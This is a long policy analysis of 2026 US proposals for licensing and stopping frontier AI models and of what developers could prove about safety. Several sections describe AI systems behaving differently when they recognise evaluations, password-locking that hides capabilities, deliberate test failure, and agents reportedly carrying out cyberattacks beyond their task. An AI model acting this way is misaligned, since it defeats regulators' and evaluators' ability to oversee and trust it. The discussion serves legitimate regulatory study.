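The secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too urgent to wait, the notice could come afterwards. If the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, for example, the developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the secretary must decide by 10 April, and the provisional order lapses on 15 April. To keep the model off the market, the secretary has to issue a final order in those five days, with written findings. The final order lasts 90 days, until 14 July, and the secretary can renew it only with new findings based on the facts at that time.

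At the hearing, the secretary has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The secretary also makes the decision, or chooses the officer who conducts the hearing. The developer can't challenge a provisional order in court, except on constitutional grounds, until a final order follows. It then has to persuade a federal court in Washington that the order is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Judges usually defer to agencies under that test, so the burden in effect moves to the developer.

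If the secretary misses the deadline for the hearing decision, the provisional order still lapses on 15 April. A final order requires that decision, and a second provisional order requires materially different facts. Government delay therefore puts the model back on the market, whereas in the drug system it keeps the product off.

Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the secretary chose otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the suspended model and new models trained largely on its output. But it would bind only the developer and its affiliates, anyone who took over their business or rights, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them. Like the Romney group's prohibition, it could come too late for weights already published.

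The same section would bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. The clause would matter to Anthropic, which the administration forced to suspend its most advanced models in June.

### State permits

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers covering outside audits, incident reporting, and disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate the people who use AI, and enforce general laws. The preemption is narrower than in the June draft, but the bill as introduced has no three-year expiry.

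The bill's ban on state audit rules includes any requirement that a developer obtain "certification" or "other approval" before developing or releasing a model, if its purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. A state apparently could not create an FDA for AI to license frontier models, and the bill would not create a federal licence instead.

The main proposals of 2026 compare as follows.

| Proposal | Who tests? | Who can stop a model? | Who must prove what? |
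|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | The developer, then an independent evaluator | An agency, directly or through a court | The agency must show one of four violations |
| OpenAI, June | CAISI | Only the developer | No one needs to prove that the model is safe or dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act, July | The developer, with a licensed assessor for the very largest | The commerce secretary | The secretary must show adequate evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk |
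| Anthropic, October | The developer, then an independent evaluator | A judge | The government must show an imminent risk above the harm thresholds |

### Where the measures stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by 4 December. OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's framework were company policy papers, and Anthropic's October text was a draft for members of Congress to take up.

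Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In July the news service Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. According to Newsquawk, the effort would likely either fade as it slipped into the next session or end in a narrower bill that only required disclosure. No text had been published, so people outside the talks could not tell who would have tested a model or had the power to stop it.

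In July, the House Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of the rest of the Great American AI Act, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Saxena reported that Obernolte was then hoping for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought he could combine the bills for a floor vote in December.

Democrats won at least 259 House seats in the elections, so from January Trahan's party would control the committees and the floor. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported in November that she was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. It would also preempt only state laws that are less strict than the federal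 one. Depending on the final wording, a state might then be able to require a permit.

Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, in November. Beyer also became a co-chair of the new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write AI bills. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked the incoming Congress to let the government issue stop orders halting the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

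It was not yet clear which committee would take the lead. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat due to become speaker, had declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in December, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January, with or without Trahan's changes.

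## Could a developer produce the proof that these regimes ask for?

The main federal proposals ask developers for different kinds of evidence, and most of them say little about what result a model would need.

| Proposal | Evidence from the developer | Pass mark | Who tests | Who decides on release | Duties after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Four management programmes, including one for testing | None for the model | The developer | The developer, once the oversight body has licensed the company | Report incidents |
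| Center for AI Policy bill, 2024 | Evidence of alignment; plans for tracing, monitoring and shutdown | A score that the agency would set | The developer, with evaluators advising the judges | Three judges | Keep to the permit's conditions |
| Romney group's bill, 2024 | Results of a government-designed test on weapons and hacking | No "insufficiently mitigated" risk | The developer | The developer, unless the office prohibits the model | Stop deploying if the office prohibits the model |
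| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Code, weights and other material on request | None | The Energy Department | The developer | Answer further requests |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Test summaries and risk reports | No significant risk of catastrophe after safeguards | The developer, then an independent evaluator | The developer, unless an agency or court steps in | Report on risk every six months and on incidents within 15 days |
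| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | A safety framework and a report on each model | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The developer, with a licensed assessor for the largest | The developer, unless the commerce secretary steps in | Report serious incidents within 72 hours |

Of these six, only the Center for AI Policy's bill would have made a developer wait for a decision on each model, and it left the agency to set the score. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Haykel and Kimball of Americans for Responsible Innovation complain that no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to an exception, because its assessors would judge whether those practices are adequate, but the developer could release the model whatever they concluded.

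These gaps exist partly because of politics and partly because nobody has yet worked out what a frontier developer could be asked to prove.

### Why aircraft and drugs are easier to test

The FAA can ask for failure probabilities because each part of an aircraft has a defined job, so engineers can say exactly what counts as a failure. The elevators on the tail, for example, have to move when the pilot pulls back on the controls. For failures that would bring down an airliner, FAA guidance sets a target of about one in a billion per flight hour. No manufacturer could demonstrate that rate by flying, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

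Engineers calculate the figure instead. If two independent actuators each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. The FAA relies on similar arithmetic for commercial space launches. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for an AI regulator modelled mainly on the FAA, cites the agency's rule that the expected number of casualties from debris, toxic gas and blast must not exceed 0.0001.

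Drug companies can rarely calculate a drug's effects from its chemical structure, so they run trials. A trial works because the company specifies in advance the disease, the patients, the dose and the outcome it will measure.

A general-purpose model fits neither method. Its weights are not components with known failure rates that a developer could multiply together. It also has no single use to test, since the same model may help with homework and run a company's software. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, contrast this with car crash tests, which work because engineers design them to mimic common accidents. When a developer trains a foundation model (a general model that others adapt to many tasks), nobody knows all the ways it will be used. Guha and colleagues ask how a regulator can set a standard for a technology that researchers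 call "taskless".

The FDA's experience with medical AI suggests that the main obstacle is frontier AI's lack of a defined use. By August 2024 the agency had approved 950 medical devices that contain AI, the first in 1995. Each had a medical purpose against which the agency could judge it. Updates are difficult to regulate even for these devices. The FDA has begun to let manufacturers agree on a plan for limited changes in advance, but, as Guha and colleagues note, such a plan does not cover a move to a new setting or a different group of patients. A frontier developer may add tools, change the safeguards and retrain its model within months, and each time the regulator would have to decide whether the old approval still held.

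Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions that its trials never covered, so the FDA doesn't require proof for every use either. But a doctor who does this has trained for years and is responsible for the result, while anyone can type a request into a chatbot.

A better reply is that the regulator doesn't need to test every use if it can list the outcomes it wants to prevent, as *Certified Safe* proposes. Before and during training, the regulator and the developer would write a certification basis like the FAA's, which would list the requirements for the model and its safeguards, and agree on an experiment to test each one. The FAA similarly bases rules on what might go wrong during a flight. For example, it requires an emergency way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit in case both pilots collapse.

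*Certified Safe* classes its challenges as shallow, blurry or deep, and rates both writing the list and showing compliance with it as deep. Regulators might miss a danger because nobody has seen it before, or assume that future disasters will resemble past ones. They might also check each danger separately and overlook what happens when several safeguards fail together. Aviation regulators face all these problems too, but they have had decades of accidents to learn from.

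Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell doubt that the FDA analogy holds. Their paper *An FDA for AI?* (2024) describes an "inapposite mapping" between AI and the "large samples and well-defined risks" of approval regulation (quoted in *Certified Safe*). The FDA has more than a century of data on how drugs hurt people. AI regulators have no such record for the catastrophes that worry them most, and nobody wants the catastrophes that would supply one. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval regulation, but they recommend that governments first learn from lighter forms of AI regulation and improve their testing methods.

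*Certified Safe* answers that a regulator might not need exact probabilities. It could require developers to reduce each risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", provided that the remaining risk was not plainly unacceptable. Safety regulators elsewhere use this standard, but officials would still have to decide when a further safeguard would cost too much, and whether the remaining chance of an engineered pandemic is acceptable, without knowing what that chance is.

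### What can a dangerous-capability evaluation show?

Testers can prove that a model has a dangerous capability by finding it. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that Mythos could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. This prompted the White House to consider government review of the most capable models before release. A Hoover Institution paper on AI regulation notes that the voluntary order that followed in June expressly rules out any reading that would authorize compulsory licensing.

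A positive result does not show how much danger the model adds. In 2023, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had no scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots for help causing a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four possible pathogens and described how someone might obtain them. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. They argued that regulators might do more good by controlling laboratories and raw materials. Their comparison concerns the chatbots of 2023, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026. The method is still sound, though, and the baseline in the Romney group's bill relies on the same kind of comparison.

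A negative result proves much less. Suppose testers try 3,000 times to get instructions that a model should refuse to give, and every attempt fails. They can be 95% confident that the true success rate for attempts of that kind is below about one in 1,000. If the public made 100,000 such attempts a day, up to 100 might still succeed. The calculation also assumes that the testers' attempts resemble those of real attackers, which the testers cannot know in advance.

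The model may also become more capable after the test, as users find better prompts and developers connect it to search engines, laboratory software or other models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) therefore recommends that developers repeat their risk assessments whenever they learn something significant about a released model. This works for an online service, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. Developers can't withdraw published weights, so a second assessment could only inform the public about risks it already faces.

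A dishonest developer could fake a negative result. Researchers have shown that a model can be "password-locked", so that it performs like a weaker model until someone enters a secret phrase. *Certified Safe* suggests that the regulator repeat a random or secret selection of the developer's tests and build private tests of its own. It also calls for assurance that the model under test is the one whose training the regulator oversaw.

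Those precautions would not help if the model itself behaved differently when tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether frontier models could tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one example of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the evaluation about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and people scored 92%.

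An evaluation is useful only if the model behaves the same way afterwards. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily cheat on it, but a regulator could no longer assume that its behaviour will stay the same. The problem is worst for tests of a model's willingness to deceive or resist control, because a model that behaved well only under observation would pass them. Tests of ability are less affected, since a model cannot solve a problem that is beyond it, although it could still fail on purpose.

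Models have also become too capable for some of the tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR said that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a licence had required a time horizon below 40 hours, nobody could have told the developer of a model estimated above 16 hours whether it qualified. New tasks would fix this for a while, but a pass mark in a statute would still go out of date within a few years because, as *Certified Safe* observed in 2024, almost every benchmark for frontier AI becomes too easy in that time.

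### Should the regulator approve the model or the application?

Since a general-purpose model has no fixed use, one option is to review the specific applications built on it. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group that studies the power of the technology industry, concluded that FDA methods work best on finished applications, where a reviewer can check whether the product is safe and does what its maker claims. For the underlying models, it called the difficulty of foreseeing every harm "potentially intractable". It suggested borrowing from financial regulation, which deals with risks that spread through a whole system, and said that developers should at least document their models and training data so that others can evaluate the applications they build on those models.

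That would suit a hospital that buys an AI tool to read scans. But, like IBM's proposal at the 2023 hearings, it would not cover someone who uses the underlying model to plan an attack.

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop instead recommended FDA-style oversight for the foundation models themselves, with the burden of proof on developers before release and continued scrutiny afterwards. This puts the duty on the company best able to change the model, but the company still needs a test that regulators trust. In *Safety first?* (2024), the institute judged that the British government's AI Safety Institute was so far failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems were safe. It called for more work on how systems behave in particular settings, which repeats much of the AI Now Institute's argument.

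The two approaches can be combined, even though their proponents disagree. A regulator can leave medical accuracy to the review of medical products and test the general model only for a few dangers that do not depend on any legitimate use, such as help with biological weapons. The Romney group's bill took this narrower course, which left out any danger not on its list.

Anderljung and 23 co-authors, who included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, thought that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They stressed most that governments should first develop standards, get information from developers and hire experts. Licences should come later and only for the riskiest work, if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other methods looked inadequate. Not all 24 endorsed every claim in the paper.

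They proposed that a developer seeking to release a model assess its dangerous capabilities and how well people can control it, let outside experts examine it, and follow a set procedure for matching safeguards to the risk. They also thought a licence might be necessary during development, because a model could be stolen or used in-house before release. For that licence, the developer would show that it had good security and had assessed the risks of the training run, which is much easier than proving the safety of a model that does not yet exist.

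Guha and colleagues were more doubtful, expecting many developers to evade a licensing system and cheaper, smaller models to fall below its thresholds. They favoured first trying regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. In Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a shorter brief on the same research, they warned that setting up an agency, criteria and test standards would take "months, if not years".

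Three years later, the preparation is incomplete. CSIS reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release. The government therefore has some of the access that Anderljung and colleagues wanted, but there is still no agreed result that a model must achieve. Evidence of serious danger, one of their conditions for licensing, has appeared before the standards that were supposed to come first.

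### Can safety cases replace a single test?

A developer that cannot prove safety with one test might still make a good argument from many kinds of evidence. Such an argument is called a safety case, and Marcus asked for one at the first Senate hearing. Operators in other dangerous industries have long used safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that each one covers deployment in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

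Suppose a developer wants to offer a model as an online service and claims that it will not help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer could show that the model lacks the knowledge. If the model has the knowledge, the developer could show that filters block nearly all dangerous answers, staff catch users who keep trying, and security is good enough to keep thieves from copying the weights. A reviewer can then examine each part and ask what would happen if it failed. The developer has to prove only that the whole arrangement is safe enough, not that the model itself is harmless.

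A permit based on this case should cover just the online service, because only the claim about the model's knowledge would still hold if the developer published the weights.

*Certified Safe* describes a method for estimating how likely such an argument is to be right, in which the regulator and the developer assign a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities. They might be 99.7% confident that a model does not make racist decisions. If a case needs 20 independent claims to be true, and each is 99.7% certain, the chance that all of them hold is about 94%. With 100 claims, it falls to 74%. But the claims are seldom independent, because one attack may defeat both the filters and the monitoring. The percentages are also largely judgments. The arithmetic is therefore more useful for finding the weak parts of a case than for deciding whether to approve it.

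In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue, which would place the check earlier than most of the proposals in the table. Altman spoke in 2023 of a standard that a model must pass before training, when there is no model to test. During a run, the developer can test the partly trained model. But it would also have to predict what the rest of the run would add, which is harder to support with evidence. *Certified Safe* proposes that developers forecast a model's capabilities before training and compare the forecasts with test results during the run. If the forecasts kept proving wrong, the developer would have a weak case for continuing.

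A safety case also needs a critic, because the company that writes it wants it to conclude that the system is safe. The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors could review the largest developers' safety cases. However, Haykel and Kimball say that no independent private market for such reviews exists yet, and ARI wants the government to do them until one develops. Guha and colleagues found that AI auditors lack uniform criteria and may struggle to stay independent of the companies they audit. Without an agreed standard, a developer could also look for the assessor most likely to accept its safety case.

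### What should a regulator do without proof?

The regulator could refuse a license to a developer that can't produce the proof. The Center for AI Policy's bill would have done this for its most dangerous tier, which required something like a mathematical proof of alignment. *Certified Safe* would likewise withhold its certificate until the developer had met every requirement on the list. Refusal makes sense if one mistake could kill a great many people and nobody could reverse it, but the public would lose a useful model that may have been safe all along. Guha and colleagues warn that requirements which are too onerous could work as a "(partial) ban in practice", and a standard that no developer can meet would clearly have that effect.

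Approval with conditions requires less proof. The Center for AI Policy's high-concern permits would have named the users allowed access to a model, and the Romney group's original framework would have let developers offer riskier models to vetted customers. Anderljung and colleagues expected many models to be released with safeguards that match the assessed risk. The regulator can limit access to a small group at first and widen it after seeing the results, much as Marcus suggested in 2023. Such conditions are almost useless once the model's weights are public.

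The regulator could also accept good process in place of proof. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework implied this, since a company could get its licence by running four programmes. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. The states have taken the same approach. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, six of them state bills, and found that all nine would have developers write a safety framework, assess risks, reduce them and publish the framework. They differed on outside evaluation, which Illinois requires but California and New York dropped from their bills before enactment.

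*From Principles to Rules* (2024) makes the best case for starting with process. It recommends that governments first require developers to follow broad safety principles, watch closely how they do so, and write more specific rules as they learn what works. A regulator that set detailed tests too early would make companies spend money on the wrong ones. But this approach depends on officials who can judge whether a long risk assessment is also a serious one, and on standards that companies cannot loosen for themselves. ARI says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

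The remaining proposals would let a developer release a model after inconclusive tests. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and OpenAI's blueprint, even a bad result would not delay a release. The Romney group's bill, Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act would let the government intervene, but only after finding the danger or violation specified in the text. An evaluation that finds nothing may therefore not be enough to get a permit where the developer has to prove safety, but it leaves officials with no grounds to act where the government has to prove danger.

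## Did supporters expect licensing to slow development?

A law requiring developers to prove that a model was safe would delay any developer that couldn't. Most of the people who asked for licences in 2023 said little about delay, and several promised that good rules would not hold the industry back. Others were willing to delay a system's release until its developer had dealt with the danger. By autumn 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were saying that frontier development itself had to slow down.

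### Blumenthal, Altman and the Center for AI Policy

Blumenthal said when he opened the May 2023 hearing that "sensible safeguards are not in opposition to innovation," according to Hendrix's transcript. He argued that people would not accept AI they did not trust, so accountability would help the industry move ahead. In July he said the White House's voluntary commitments on testing and transparency had shown that such goals "will not stifle innovation." That was weak evidence, because the companies had chosen to accept those commitments and Blumenthal called them unenforceable at the same hearing.

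Altman was more worried about delay. When Welch asked about the dangers of a new agency, he said it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He wanted to keep the scope narrow, with the pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead rather than on start-ups or open-source projects. That would protect small companies, but it doesn't settle how long the leaders would have to wait. Under Microsoft's plan, which Smith presented that September, the most capable models would have needed a license, but developers would only have had to notify the agency before a large training run.

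The Center for AI Policy also stressed how much AI its permit bill would leave alone. Green-Lowe promised "narrowly targeted rules" that would help people enjoy the benefits of AI while reducing catastrophic risks. A commenter on *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, thezvi's review on the forum LessWrong, supported restrictions for a very different reason. The commenter wrote that the whole point was to make fast technological advance "reliably and generally halt", and warned that countries without such a law could carry on.

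The two descriptions are compatible, though one forum comment doesn't establish the group's policy. A bill can exempt weather models and almost every start-up and still stop the largest training runs in the country. This bill's conditions for its top tier were nearly impossible to meet, so they came close to a ban.

### Russell, Bengio and Marcus

Russell sounded like Blumenthal when he told the July hearing that "there is no real trade-off between safety and innovation", but he gave a different reason. In Hendrix's transcript, he says that an AI system that harms people "is simply not good AI". If harmful systems don't count as innovation, keeping them off the market doesn't reduce innovation. He expected researchers eventually to develop provably safe forms of AI, which governments could then require. Until then, his recall rule would apply, and a company that spent a year looking for a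 fix would regard that year as a delay.

Bengio said society needed more time. He and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but now thought it might be a few years or decades away. A timeline of about five years worried him because "we'll need more time" to reduce the threats to democracy and national security. As an immediate step, he suggested not releasing more large pre-trained models. He said governments could enforce this because very few companies could train them. He also wanted the world to invest at least as much in safety as in making AI more capable, which could help safety catch up without slowing development.

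Marcus wanted to delay mass deployment but not research, which he thought the country needed "to keep pace with our foreign rivals". Under his plan, a developer could keep improving a model while reviewers decided whether 100 million people should have it.

### What they said about a six-month pause

In May 2023, Hawley asked the witnesses about the open letter calling for a six-month pause, which he described as a moratorium on any further AI development. Marcus, who had signed the letter, corrected him, saying that it covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4 and asked for more research on trustworthy AI. Marcus later agreed with Booker that a pause was not realistic, and said he had signed to draw attention to the problem.

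Altman told Hawley that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, so by his account a six-month pause would not have delayed OpenAI's next major model. He objected to stopping for a fixed time and asked whether developers would then pause for another six months or come up with some rules. He wanted audits and safety standards, "not a calendar clock pause". He expected that OpenAI would at some point find something it did not understand and would need to stop, but he had not seen that yet.

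Montgomery preferred to use the time to work on ethics and responsible technology. When Hawley suggested that a pause would help with that, she replied that she was not sure how practical it was. Blumenthal favoured safeguards but opposed "a flat stop sign", because scientists and adversaries in other countries would not stop. Booker said that "nobody's pausing" and that there was no institution to enforce a pause.

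A pause and a licence would both stop work, but a pause applies to every developer above the threshold, whatever precautions it has taken, and ends on a set date even if nobody has learned anything. A licence holds up a developer until it meets the conditions, which might take a careful company a week and a careless one years. If nobody can meet the conditions, licensing becomes a pause with no end date. Altman's question about what happens after six months therefore applies to licensing too, since his standards would need to cover what a developer should do after its model failed.

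Licensing would address Booker's point about enforcement by creating the missing enforcement body, but not Blumenthal's, because an American licence would not bind a laboratory in China.

### Can a licence avoid causing delay?

A licence that never delays anyone must either approve every model or require only tests that developers already do. For example, a licence that required only the tests OpenAI ran on GPT-4 anyway would not have delayed that model or made it any safer. It would have affected only a developer that planned to test less, and that developer would have had to wait.

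In 2026, thezvi wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major laboratories already tested their models before release, and that it would be insane not to. He thought a law requiring them to continue would change little unless the test results could affect what happened next. This argument is a serious problem for the promise of safety without delay.

The best reply to the concern that licensing would slow development is that developers already lose time because there is no settled rule. If a company knows a year in advance what it will have to show, it can prepare the evidence while it trains the model, and it runs less risk of an unexpected government order after launch. Aircraft makers already have much of this certainty, but AI developers would first need written standards like the FAA's.

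A common rule would also reduce the pressure to cut testing short. Suppose two companies each want to test a new model for three months, but each fears the other will launch after one. Both then launch after one month. If a licence requires three months of tests, neither loses customers to the other by doing them. Amodei made a similar point in September 2026, warning that competition could increase the risks if companies focused too much on speed.

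The reply is convincing about competition between companies under the same law. But it does not show that licensing causes no delay, because in this example the public gets both models two months later. The reply would also fail if a third company, outside American jurisdiction, launched after one month and took the customers.

Supporters have a better case if they mean that requiring a licence for release need not slow development. During those two extra months, both companies could train their next models and use the unreleased ones to help. That would maintain the pace of development but defeat part of the purpose of licensing. Altman told Coons in 2023 that building a very powerful system in secret and then "dropping it on the world all at once" would not go well. He wanted to release weaker systems early so that people could learn their limits. If a licence delayed release for long but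 did not restrict in-house use, developers would have much stronger models by the time the public saw the previous ones.

### Altman in 2023, 2025 and 2026

On 8 May 2025, two years after he had asked senators for a licensing agency, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Ted Cruz, its Republican chairman, asked what a heavy-handed system of prior approval on the European model would do to the American lead in AI. Altman said it would be "disastrous".

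Cruz had worded the question to invite that answer, and Altman could have opposed a heavy-handed system while still supporting a light one. But a test that a model must pass before deployment is a form of prior approval, and Altman had asked for one in 2023. At the time, he treated the loss of America's lead as a danger that a well-designed agency could avoid. In 2025 he presented it to senators as a reason not to create a prior approval system.

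On 12 September 2026 he took a third position. Replying to an essay Amodei published that day, he said, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Financial Express, *'We must slow the pace'*). He said that OpenAI had been discussing this in recent weeks, and promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. That month OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules, and for safety cases before frontier training runs continue.

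A compulsory safety case could delay a model at an earlier stage than the pre-deployment tests Altman described in 2023. It would work as a licence only if somebody outside the company could reject the case, and OpenAI's June blueprint did not include that power. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Altman's reply did not fully endorse Amodei's plan. Altman had clearly changed his mind about the pace of development, but it was less clear whether he again wanted the government to have the final say.

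### Amodei's path to slowing down

In July 2023, Amodei told the senators that securing the supply of chips would give the country "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies" without giving up its lead, which implies that even then he expected strict rules to slow development somewhat.

In January 2026, Anthropic was still asking mainly for transparency. Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* called transparency laws "the right place to start" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei essentially reaffirmed that he would keep racing because others would go ahead regardless.

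By June, Dario Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he compared the political system to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. He thought very powerful AI might arrive within one or two years, and he wanted politicians to hurry. Three months later, he also wanted AI developers to slow down.

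In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives two reasons for the change. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task. Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents with similar faults could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

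He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. In his view, companies could keep training models, but they should take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators should confirm that they had done so.

Amodei published a second part on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes him as saying that the industry must "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believed that developers could build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

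thezvi found this incomplete. The argument about authoritarian states works against a pause that binds only American companies, and thezvi wanted Amodei to say whether he would support one that bound everybody. He also saw no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that it could no longer build AI safely. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected that slowing down was not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

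### Does Amodei want a licence?

Amodei wants the law to slow development, but mostly without a licence. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes his September essay as saying that "the most effective method of pacing is via regulation" covering every American frontier company. Because laws take time, he also wanted companies to agree on standards voluntarily, with government support where coordination between competitors might be illegal. He proposed tighter export controls on China and a deal with it. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the deal would require tests before release and limit how fast AI could improve itself.

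The November essay has five principles for legislation. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they started training it, when they started using it in-house, and when they released it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, an arrangement that Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* compares to banking supervision. The other two principles deal most directly with pace.

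One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for any new model much more capable than earlier ones. During that time, its developer could not use it to improve the next generation, except for safety work, and human researchers could study it. An agency could extend the period, but the developer would not need permission to proceed once it ended. The FDA's 30-day wait before drug trials works in a similar way. This is a narrow version of the "calendar clock pause" that Altman rejected in 2023, since it applies to a single use of a single model.

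The other principle would let an agency block training or deployment when a model passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei preferred this to a cap on computing power but did not say what the thresholds should be. The rule would be a licence if Congress required developers to get the agency's approval before crossing a threshold, or a stop order if the agency first had to find a shortfall in safety. A power to "block" suggests a stop order, although Amodei also said compliance should be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and drugs.

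Anthropic has tried milder measures itself. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it delayed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and better protect the weights. It may wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by then. Small-scale research has continued during the delay. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day version of the waiting period, less than a quarter of the shortest Amodei wants in law. According to Diario TI, Amodei presented these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

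These delays are small compared with the extra year or two that he hoped for. Almost nine six-week delays would be needed to add up to a year. If each waiting period set the next model back by its full length, a year would take four 90-day periods or about six 60-day periods. The actual delay would probably be shorter, since staff could keep working with older models. Most of the extra time would therefore have to come from the agency's extensions or orders to block a model.

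The plan also depends on honest reporting. thezvi doubted that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He noted that Anthropic itself had written one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another as its own policy. He thought the evaluators the laboratories had let in were not getting the full access they had been promised. The waiting period would also need evaluators, because people outside a company could hardly tell whether its engineers were using a new model to build the next one.

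## Why did opponents expect harm from licensing?

Opponents of licensing made two conflicting forecasts. In one, developers wait for permission and everybody gets new AI later. In the other, OpenAI and Google get their licences promptly and carry on as before, while their challengers never reach the frontier. Some critics predicted both. In October 2023, Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng called licensing a "colossally dumb idea" and said it "would crush innovation", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). He also said large companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Those companies would be unlikely to ask for a law that crushed their own innovation, so Ng's claims are consistent only if licensing mainly holds back everyone else. In that case, it would do little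 to slow the most powerful models.

### Lost innovation and competition with China

Licensing could reduce innovation even if the regulator were quick and fair, because a developer has to spend most of its money before it learns whether it may sell the result. Suppose a company can train a model for $1 billion and expects to earn $1.3 billion from it if the regulator approves. It needs about a 77% chance of approval to break even, so if it puts the chance at 70%, it won't train the model. In a review of the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, thezvi worried that a developer could build an expensive system and then be refused approval for reasons it could not have predicted. Officials would also get far more blame for approving a model that caused a disaster than for models that were never built, since the public never sees those.

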